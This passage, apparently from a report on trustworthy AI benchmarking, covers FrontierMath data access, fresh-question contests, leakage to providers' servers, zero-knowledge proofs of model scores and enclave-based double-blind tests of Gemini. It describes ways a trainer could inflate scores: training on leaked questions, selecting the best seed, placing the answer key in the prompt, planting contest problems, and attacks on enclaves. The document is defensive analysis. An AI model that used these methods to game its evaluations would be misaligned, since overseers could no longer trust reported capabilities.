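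Economic theory also supports keeping trainers uncertain about what will count. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues review models of people who adapt to a known rule for judging them. In one, by Ederer and colleagues, an employer announces that one of two scoring schemes will apply and chooses between them at random, so the worker has to spread effort across several measures. This can beat the best fully transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which measures come easily. Truong and colleagues add that a random test must also stay hidden, because a trainer who already has the questions faces no uncertainty.

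### Questions that did not exist at the deadline

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, set up a coding contest called the K Prize. In *Konwinski Prize* (2024), he promised $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench. The fixes for the old test set were already in public code, so hiding it would not have helped. Konwinski's team therefore adapted SWE-bench's collection software to gather new bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub after entries closed.

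The first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams. The organisers started collecting the test only after that, according to Konwinski's *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025). They planned to announce the first prizes on 11 June and accepted no submissions in the meantime, so entrants had to wait about three months for their real scores. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000.

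By contrast, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The gap could reflect differences in the models and problems as well as contamination. The K Prize accepted only models with open code and weights, and Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* describes it as aimed at independent developers, with Kaggle supplying computing power to those who could not afford it. The SWE-bench Verified scores are more recent and come from the strongest commercial models. The K Prize problems may also have been harder, since OpenAI had tried to remove impossible tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Running the same model on both tests would be more informative than comparing their top scores.

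Verifiers have to trust Konwinski's team to collect problems by the announced rule, and Kaggle to run the models as submitted. They don't have to trust the entrants with the questions, because entrants hand over their models and never receive the test. But anyone can file a bug report on GitHub, so an entrant could still plant problems that their own model solves. A contest with this much money at stake should probably ignore reports from new accounts.

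The design also excludes any company that won't hand over its model. For those companies, the evaluator has to keep a secret test and decide who may see it.

### Who had copies of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group, announced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. The problems were not public, but OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would rank, had most of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to their statements and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, including OpenAI's rivals.

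Epoch's contract barred it from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. It then named OpenAI as a partner but still didn't explain who owned the problems or had copies. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's record score.

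Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted the failure in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. A company could keep to the agreement as he described it and still use the scores to choose between versions of a model, which would break the feedback condition. OpenAI has said that it did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check that statement or whether OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems.

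Epoch's main safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems, but it was still finalising them when it published the clarification. OpenAI would also receive and own the problem statements, and Epoch would withhold only the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer accused those involved of obscuring the facts and objected that the holdout should have tested o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection was reasonable, because a company that has the statements can pay experts for the solutions.

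Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It later built a stronger holdout for Tier 4, an additional set of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch held back both for the other 20.

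This split allows a rough check for contamination. Epoch AI reported separate scores for GPT-5.4 Pro and, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held back the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI did not have, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch notes that neither of that model's differences is statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance. With only 53 held-back solutions in Tiers 1–3, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 15 points, so the comparison could easily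 miss a real ten-point advantage. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard. If the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier, that could hide some benefit from having seen the others.

A dataset commitment would not have revealed that OpenAI had a copy. That required Epoch to list everyone with access.

### Testing a model on its trainer's own servers

An evaluator that keeps its problems secret still has to send them to the trainer when it tests a model that runs only on the trainer's computers. Epoch entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website to test GPT-5.2 Pro, because its usual software connection kept timing out. This sent the 20 problems it had held back from OpenAI to OpenAI's servers, but not their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes Epoch doing the same in an earlier comparison of GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and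 Grok 4 Heavy, which gave Google and xAI the problems too.

Encrypting the connection doesn't hide the questions from the company running the model, because its server has to decrypt each question before the model can process it. The company may then keep the question in its logs, for instance to investigate abuse, and may train on it if its terms of use allow. A dishonest company could easily find the test by looking for the evaluator's account or a burst of exam questions, though it would still have to work out the answers.

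Researchers have exposed a great deal of test data this way. *TRUCE* cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, totalling 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The survey counted cases where the access route did not rule out training on users' data, so it does not show that OpenAI trained on those items. *TRUCE* also notes that even a company that wants to exclude test questions from its training data may struggle to recognise them.

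Some evaluators use a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company promises not to store the questions or the model's answers. The mathematician Anna Gilbert helped write problems for First Proof's second batch. The group prepared about 20 and first tried them on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to see whether a model could already solve them. Gilbert says in *First Proof, Second Proof* that they sent the problems under a zero-data-retention policy through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. This was stricter than the arrangement for the first batch, under which Google and OpenAI would keep the questions for a limited time.

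Such an agreement gives the evaluator a legal claim if the company breaks it, but no way to detect a breach. The first sign might be contamination in a later model, which is hard to prove. With an intermediary like OpenRouter, the evaluator has to trust a second company. The agreement is still worth having, because it stops an honest company from collecting the questions by accident.

An evaluator who won't rely on a promise has to retire each question after using it once on an outside server. A pool of 5,000 questions then lasts for ten tests of 500. If the evaluator instead keeps all the questions in the pool, and the trainer saves and trains on every question that arrives, 10% of the pool has leaked after one test, and the trainer's next model scores 64% instead of 60%. After five tests, about 41% has leaked and the model scores 76%. After ten, it scores 86%, though it is no better at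 new questions.

If an expert needs one day to write and check a question, replacing 500 of them after each test takes more than two years of one person's work. The evaluator can reduce this work by testing many models on the same questions at about the same time, before any trainer can use the questions its servers have received.

### Bringing the model to the questions

If the evaluator can get a copy of the model, the trainer doesn't need to receive the questions. *TRUCE* describes two ways to do this without special technology. The benchmark's owner can download an open-weight model and run it privately, or a third party can receive both the model and the questions. Both require trusting someone to keep the secrets and report the score honestly.

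NIST's tests of face-recognition software are a long-running example. Truong and colleagues explain that NIST runs every company's software in one standard environment, on photographs the companies have never seen, and often keeps the photographs secret after publishing the results. NIST can therefore reuse them, though each published score still gives the companies a little feedback. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high because it is a neutral government body. They are more wary of private companies that run secret tests while selling access or advice to the trainers they rank, which could shape the tests to favour their clients. They recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test is meant to measure, how it is scored and the evidence that it is valid.

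This would let outsiders criticise the test's design, but they still couldn't check individual questions or repeat the test. Al-Lawati and colleagues make the same objection to private benchmarks in general. Leading AI companies are also reluctant to give anyone their models' weights. A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, could reduce how much trust both sides need.

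ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles and simple games, uses a different set of tasks for each level of exposure. (Its ARC-AGI tests are unrelated to the ARC science questions.) Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation uses a semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, so the companies' servers receive those tasks. It keeps a private set for contest entries, which run on Kaggle without internet access. A leak from the semi-private set therefore doesn't spoil the contest.

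A verifier has to trust every company whose servers have received the semi-private tasks, but only ARC Prize and Kaggle for the private set. However, the private set covers only models that somebody is willing to submit. ARC Prize (2026) announced that the first milestone prizes in the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 went to open-source entries, and that the winning team, Tufa Labs, used a small open language model. A much higher score on the semi-private set than on an equally hard private one would look suspicious, but nobody can make that comparison for a commercial model that never takes the private test.

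### What constant renewal costs

Al-Lawati and colleagues write that replacing the questions regularly takes a lot of work and makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's.

For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof tested five AI systems on ten new problems over four days. Thirty expert reviewers then spent two days grading the solutions, and the organisers published the problems, solutions, reviews and logs five days later (First Proof, 2026). The next batch, in January 2027, will need new problems and another round of grading. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost only $36, so the experts' time is almost certainly the larger expense.

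GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems. ProofCouncil, which makes many calls to the same OpenAI model and checks the results, solved 9. Each solved two more than in the second batch, and First Proof concludes that the leading systems improved. That is probably true, but two batches of ten different problems are weak evidence for it. For ProofCouncil's rise from 7 to 9, the 95% margin of error is roughly 34 percentage points, well above the gain of 20. The two gains also aren't independent evidence, because both systems use the same model and a slightly easier batch would have helped both.

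The grading is also somewhat uncertain. First Proof's figures imply that ProofCouncil solved 7 problems in the second batch. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives the best score as 6, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives it as "six or seven". The sources may have counted nearly correct proofs differently, which matters when one problem is worth 10 points.

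A better comparison would run last season's models on this season's problems. This is fair to both the older and newer models, because the older ones were also finished before anyone wrote the new problems, and it removes differences in difficulty between batches. This comparison requires the older models to remain available. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, and then nobody can test it again.

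Correcting a test can also break comparisons. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 problems in the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* treats the old and new versions as separate benchmarks, so a model tested only on the old one has no score on the new one.

Epoch AI is trying another approach with 68 mathematics problems that nobody was known to have solved as of August 2026. The problems are public, but there are no answers to leak yet. As people or AI systems solve them, the solutions will enter training data. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* therefore proposes dropping every problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. If 20 problems had been solved by then, old and new models would both get a score out of 48.

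This keeps models comparable without new questions, but it relies on trainers to say truthfully when their data ends, and it would miss a solution that a trainer had found and kept private. The list will also get harder as it shrinks, because the easier problems are likely to be solved first. Two models compared on the remaining problems would still be on equal terms, but both would score lower than on the original 68.

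## Proving that a fixed model earned the reported score

A trainer could publish a hash of a model's weights, receive 500 new questions and pay mathematicians to answer them. The hash commits the trainer to a particular model, but it isn't evidence that the trainer ran that model. If the evaluator runs the test instead, they can misreport the result. The third condition, that whoever ran the test computed the score truthfully, therefore needs its own evidence.

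The trainer can attach a zero-knowledge proof to the score to show that a fixed model earned it. Alternatively, the two parties can run the test inside a secure enclave, whose chip signs a statement of what it ran.

### From a weight hash to a proven score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the whole process in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

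1. The trainer converts the model into a circuit, which is a fixed list of the arithmetic steps that turn a question into an answer. Software derives two keys from the circuit. The trainer makes proofs with a large proving key, and anyone can check them with a small verification key.
2. The trainer runs the model on the test questions as usual and records the answers.
3. For each question, the trainer makes a proof that weights with the published hash, put through the circuit with this question, produce this answer. The question, the answer and the hash are public, while the weights stay secret.
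4. The trainer combines the proofs into a claim about the whole test.

The easiest way to combine them is to publish all 500 proofs. Anyone can then check each one, confirm that they all have the same weight hash and count the correct answers. But this exposes the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The trainer can instead make one more proof that all 500 proofs are valid, that their hashes match and that 400 of the answers agree with the key. Outsiders then learn only the score, so they can't look for patterns in the mistakes, such as a face-recognition system making fewer mistakes on white and male faces.

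Marking a multiple-choice answer takes a single comparison, which is easy to include in the proof. A coding test like HumanEval is much harder if the trainer wants to keep the answers private. The trainer would have to prove that the model produced each word fragment in the right order, and then prove what happened when the finished program ran. (P4Bench avoids this difficulty by proving only that an answer is right, whoever found it.)

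### How a short check can expose a false calculation

Checking a proof has to be much cheaper than running the model, or the verifier might as well run it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and there is an old trick for checking such a product without repeating it. Suppose a trainer claims that $A$ times $B$ is $C$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

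The last entry of $C$ should be 50. The verifier picks a random list of numbers $r$, say $(1, 2)$, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

The left side is $(63, 143)$ and the right side is $(63, 145)$, so the claim is false. The check would have missed the error with a different list, such as $(1, 0)$, so the trainer mustn't know $r$ in advance. Proof systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime $p$, and a wrong product then passes with probability at most $1/p$.

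Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

In practice the verifier never sees the matrices. The trainer commits to them first, and a hash of the commitments determines $r$, so the trainer can't choose a false $C$ to suit $r$. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies a more elaborate check of the same kind to language models. It uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and draws further random numbers from a larger set, which lowers the chance of accepting a false proof to about $2^{-103}$.

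### What a proof costs

In 2024, South and colleagues took 0.3 seconds to make a proof for a network with 3,600 parameters. For their language model, which had 250,000 parameters and was very small by today's standards, each proof took 2,781 seconds and required a 219 GB proving key. A language model runs once for every token it writes, so each token needs a separate proof. A test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers would have taken 16 days on one machine, and answers of 100 tokens each would have taken more than four years.

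Specialised systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, another system from 2024, takes 388.3 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a quicker alternative. The remaining figures in the table come from Solberg, who built Sable and describes zkGPT and Anthropic's FlashProve for comparison.

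| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per run | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | about 22 s per run | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s per 4,096 tokens | No |

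*The systems ran on different hardware. FlashProve's figure is an average over batches of 24.*

FlashProve normally proves just one token, the model's most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. That suits multiple-choice tests. At the reported speed of about 111 tokens per second, proving the answers to 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about an hour and a quarter on one H100 graphics processor.

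Sable covers whole replies, so it suits longer answers. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, and 500 such proofs would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one processor. Solberg's longest proven sequence had 16,384 tokens, too short for many tests of AI agents. Without a graphics processor, proving is still slow even for small models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57.1 tokens per minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters.

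Sable's proofs also leak a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, which is 38 tests of 500 questions at one proof per question. Solberg therefore intends the system for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. But anyone with a suitable graphics processor can download an open-weight model and rerun the test. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so a rerun would take about 2 seconds per 4,096 tokens, while checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof is mainly useful to people who don't have the hardware to run the model.

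FlashProve is the more relevant system for closed models, which a verifier can't rerun. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what a well-tuned server needs to read the same text. That would be a heavy burden on every customer's request, but a trainer could accept it for a test run once per model.

### The proven model is a whole-number copy

Language models normally compute with rounded decimals, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if we round to a whole number after every step, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Servers change the order depending on how many requests they are handling. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, so these systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

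The proven score belongs to the whole-number copy of the model. Solberg found that the copy of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Copies of two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K. Differences this small still allow a rough estimate of a model's capability, but they could change the order of two models that are a point apart.

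Song proposes checking the model as it actually runs. The provider records the calculation, and a proof covers a random sample of it, allowing for rounding. The method is meant to catch providers who secretly substitute a cheaper model, so its default settings accept a reply even if just under half of its tokens break the rules for choosing the next token.

Those settings would be useless for proving a test score. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and then answers "B". A trainer who knows that the answer is "C" could change that one letter, a third of one percent of the reply, and the proof would almost certainly still pass. Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output once the provider has run the full calculation. Lowering the tolerance from a half to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work and still wouldn't catch the changed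 letter.

The quicker method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds, but each check reveals the numbers along only one path through the network.

### Choices that a valid proof leaves open

The commitment should cover the prompt and any software around the model as well as the weights. Otherwise, a trainer could paste the answer key into the prompt and then produce a valid proof that the model got every question right.

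Language models also usually choose each token partly at random. A trainer could run the same test with 20 random seeds and prove only the best run. For a model that averages 80% on 500 questions, this could add up to about 3 points. The gain would usually be smaller, because the model gets the same result on most questions in every run. In Sable, the random numbers depend on a value from the client, so the provider can't choose them. Taking a test's seed from a public lottery drawn after the trainer publishes the weight hash would likewise stop the trainer from choosing it.

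With these choices fixed, a score proof works well with new questions. The trainer publishes the hash of the weights and prompt, the evaluator then reveals the questions, and the trainer returns the answers with a proof. The trainer's staff can read the questions, but they can't help with the answers, because every answer must come from the model the trainer fixed beforehand. This secures the first three conditions for that test without the trainer handing over the weights. The evaluator then has to retire the questions.

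### A perfect proof of a contaminated score

On a public test, proof that a fixed model earned its score is not evidence that the model hadn't seen the questions. ERNIE had memorised nearly all of HumanEval and scored 100% on it. If Baidu published a zero-knowledge proof of that score, the proof would be valid, because the model did give those answers. A proof would also be valid for a lookup table containing the whole answer key.

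The same is true of bad questions and bad grading. If the marking program accepts wrong answers, the trainer can still prove that the program awarded 80%. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation. A buyer who sees a cryptographic proof attached to a score may wrongly assume that it proves more than the arithmetic.

They also consider proving a score on a private test, identified only by its hash. A trainer could use this to show progress from one model to the next without publishing the questions. But they note that outsiders can't learn anything from such a score alone, since the trainer could have filled the test with easy questions. A regulator could write the test instead, and a zero-knowledge proof could still hide the questions from the public, but in this scheme the trainer would need to read them to run the model and make the proof.

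### Could a trainer prove that the test was not in the training data?

In principle, a trainer can prove that a model was not trained on the test questions, or at least not on exact copies of them. The trainer would first commit to all of the training data with a Merkle root, then prove that training on that data, and nothing else, produces the weights with the published hash. Finally, the trainer would prove that the test questions do not appear in the data.

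The last step needs only a short proof. To show that "banana" is missing from a dictionary, it is enough to point out that "bamboo" comes directly before "banjo". Similarly, if the trainer has sorted the committed data, opening two neighbouring entries proves that nothing lies between them. For 10 billion entries, this takes about 34 hashes per neighbour, or 2 kilobytes in total. The trainer would also have to prove that the list is sorted and complete. Since a test question may appear in the middle of a long web page, the entries would need to be short runs of words instead of whole documents, which would make the list much longer.

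The proof of training takes the most computation. Without it, a trainer could commit to clean data and train on something else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Pre-training covers trillions of tokens. At 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens, proving a run of one trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware.

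A verifier could check a random sample of the training steps instead. But contamination doesn't need many steps. If a trainer used undeclared data in 0.05% of the steps, roughly the share in the Soofi case, checking 1,000 random steps would catch it with probability

$$1 - (1-0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.39.$$

A 95% chance would take about 6,000 checks, and a single step of a large model's training often covers millions of tokens. The proof also has to start from the beginning of training, with random weights that the trainer couldn't choose. Otherwise the trainer could start with a model that had already memorised the test and prove only that the final, clean stage happened as described.

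Even a complete proof would not rule out training on reworded questions, which an n-gram filter misses for the same reason. The two versions of the bakery question share no run of words, so a trainer could train on the reworded one and truthfully prove that the original is absent. The same proof might well have succeeded for many of the leaked questions in the Soofi data.

To prove that nothing similar was in the data, the trainer would need a rule for what counts as similar, and any simple rule will miss some copies and flag some ordinary practice. For example, "A florist sells 30 bunches a day at $5 each. How much does she take in a week?" is ordinary practice with a different answer, but its wording is much closer to the original bakery question than the disguised copy's is. A language model could compare meanings instead, but then the trainer would have to prove what that model output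 for every relevant part of the training data. People would also disagree about where practice ends and copying begins.

Fixing the model before anyone writes the questions is far easier than proving that the questions were absent from its training data, and it rules out copies in any wording. Such proofs would mainly be useful for older public tests, where it is too late to fix the model first.

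### Running the test inside an enclave

A secure enclave can hide the questions from the trainer as well as the weights from the evaluator. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's cloud service.

1. The cloud computer starts an enclave with a published software image, and the enclave generates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs an attestation containing a hash of the image and the public half of the key.
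2. The trainer and the evaluator check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they have agreed to. If both match, the trainer encrypts the model with the enclave's key, and the evaluator encrypts the questions and the grading program. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model's code nor the grading program can tamper with the rest of the software. The only output is the total score.
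4. The hardware signs a second attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading program. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

An optional step beforehand compresses the model inside an enclave and certifies which original model the compressed version came from. Users can also check later that their answers come from the tested model.

*TRUCE* calls for a link between audit and evaluation. The hash of the questions provides this link, because an auditor who has read the questions can hash them and compare the result with the hash in the attestation.

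Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had little memory and no access to a graphics processor, so they compressed the model's parameters to 4 bits each.

| | Enclave | Same processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
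| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave seems to have contributed little to the lower score. The same compressed model scored 52.6% without an enclave, and 48.6% on a larger processor. With 500 questions, chance could explain differences of this size. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% to the compression and to a different limit on text length. The grader also couldn't parse about a tenth of the compressed model's answers, and excluding those, the model scored 57.4%. The paper also gives a score of 54.6% for the uncompressed model, so the real gap may be smaller than the table suggests.

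The enclave also accounts for only part of the extra cost. The enclave run cost 48 times as much as the run on a graphics processor, but running on ordinary processors without the enclave already cost about 22 times as much, so adding the enclave roughly doubled the cost. Newer graphics processors can work inside an enclave. According to Song, this slows an H100 by 2.9% when it handles 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handles one at a time.

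Even when the evaluation runs in an enclave, a trainer can use the score as feedback. The majority-vote attack needs only a total score for each submission, and it still works if the trainer can submit unlimited models, so the evaluator has to limit the number of runs.

### Testing Gemini with questions that Google could not read

In August 2026 Google and four other organisations announced a trial of this approach using unpublished questions and a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest in its family. The testers were AVERI, a US nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They belonged to a reserve that no model had processed. The Singapore institute used its own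 private questions about harmful content in a local context.

*Double Blind Evals*, a joint technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), explains the procedure. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer, here an H100 at Google Cloud, which gives them no special power except to switch it off. Both parties check the attestation and upload their code and secret files. Each then reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code. The software, PySyft, comes from the nonprofit OpenMined.

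Code review is awkward when the code is secret. The report's solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Those functions do ordinary arithmetic, such as adding two arrays, and can't send anything over the network. The evaluator can then be fairly sure that the hidden code won't send out the questions, without having to read it.

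| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Google's code for running the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Test questions | No | Yes | No |
| The model's responses | No | Yes | No |
| Results | Confidential report | Yes | No |

*Who could see what in AVERI's test.*

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the questions nor the responses. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and nobody published a score.

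The trial therefore shows that two organisations can run such a test, but it produced no score for a verifier to check. Because AVERI graded the responses outside the enclave, an attestation could at most authenticate them, and a verifier would have to trust AVERI's grades. AVERI says that it took no payment for the work and accepts no money from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google's.

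The protection of the questions was also weaker than in the design. Rewriting Gemini to use only approved open-source functions would have been too much work, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could not inspect and that the approved list did not cover. Trask and colleagues disclose this, along with two other weaknesses. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't confirm that the running copy came from it, because the build process uses private signing keys and they can't reproduce the hash without them. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

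Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This fairly describes what the system is meant to do, but AVERI relied on Google as the model's owner, the author of the uninspected code, the operator of the computer and the checker of the attestation. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position. Still, the questions were supposed to be safe even from a dishonest trainer, and in this trial that was only partly true. Using another company's cloud and an independent attestation service would end the reliance on Google as operator and checker without changing Gemini.

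Here "double-blind" means that neither side can see the other's secret files, though AVERI knew whose model it was grading. The name may also mislead readers who know it from medicine, where it means that neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment.

The trial was still a large advance on its 2024 predecessor, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the same software with GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. According to the report, which cites Nvidia's measurements, the enclave causes a slowdown of less than 5%, and most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and code review. The next technical problem is handling larger models. Flash-Lite fitted on one graphics processor, but the largest models need many, and the connections between those processors would also have to be encrypted.

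### Whom the verifier still has to trust

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the questions? | The trainer and the evaluator | Only the evaluator, if the enclave is secure |
| Who can read the weights? | Only the trainer | Only the trainer, if the enclave is secure |
| What ran? | Usually a whole-number copy | The ordinary model, if it fits |
| What does the verifier trust? | The mathematics and the proof software | The chip maker, whoever runs the computer, and the software inside |

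Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof without trusting the trainer or a chip maker, but a bug in the software could let a false proof pass. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers verified the mathematics of their protocol with the proof checker Lean, but they only tested the program that carries it out.

Trust in an enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip derives its signing key from them, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. Trask and colleagues argue that the secrets are safe unless the cloud company and the manufacturer collude against the user. That may be too optimistic, because the cloud company has physical control of the machine and might find a flaw without the manufacturer's help.

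Researchers have broken enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues mention three kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. Active attacks interfere with the enclave while it is running. Memory aliasing makes the processor treat one piece of memory as two, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second address. Some attacks need physical access to the machine, which the company hosting it always has.

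An attack that reads the enclave's memory could expose the questions or the weights. Stealing a chip's signing key would be worse for the verifier, because the thief could sign an attestation for a test that never took place. A trainer who hosts the enclave has the access and a reason to try either attack, so running it on a computer owned by someone with no stake in the score is safer.

Chip makers fix some flaws with updates. The attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, so a verifier can reject outdated versions. This doesn't help with attestations made before anyone knew about a flaw.

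Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that verifiers can choose which one to trust. This makes the score harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. Forging a matching set of results requires breaking all three, which has a probability of about 0.01%. But the questions leak if any one of them is broken, and the chance of that rises from 5% to about 14%. That is probably a good trade for questions that the evaluator will retire after the test, but probably not for a secret test that has to last for years.

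## Raising a score without seeing the questions

A trainer can meet the first three conditions and still get a misleading score. Even if the questions stay secret, nobody uses the score as feedback, and a proof shows that a fixed model earned it, the trainer usually knows what kind of test is coming. Anyone can download ARC Prize's public puzzles to see what the private ones look like, and many other evaluators publish sample questions, a paper on their methods or last year's edition. That is enough to train a model for the test, and neither a dataset commitment nor a weight hash restricts such training.

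The resulting score is accurate in the narrow sense that the model would do about as well on new questions from the same source, as long as it doesn't depend on the particular questions. The weak point is the fourth condition, that the questions represent the capability.

### What a trainer can practise

The most obvious method is to train on questions that resemble the test. A language model can turn a few dozen sample questions into thousands of new ones on the same topics, and careful trainers then check that none is a copy. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a check on 1,535 training tasks for agents that work by typing commands. The researchers checked every task for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three editions of Terminal-Bench. This kind of check can find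 a copied or paraphrased task, but it isn't designed to detect whether the 1,535 tasks together amount to practice for Terminal-Bench. The comparison also left out reference answers and private scoring criteria, so it could miss a training task that revealed a hidden grading rule.

Trainers who use other people's practice data also risk contaminating a model without realizing it. Prasad and colleagues point out that test content can reach a model indirectly, through datasets derived from a benchmark.

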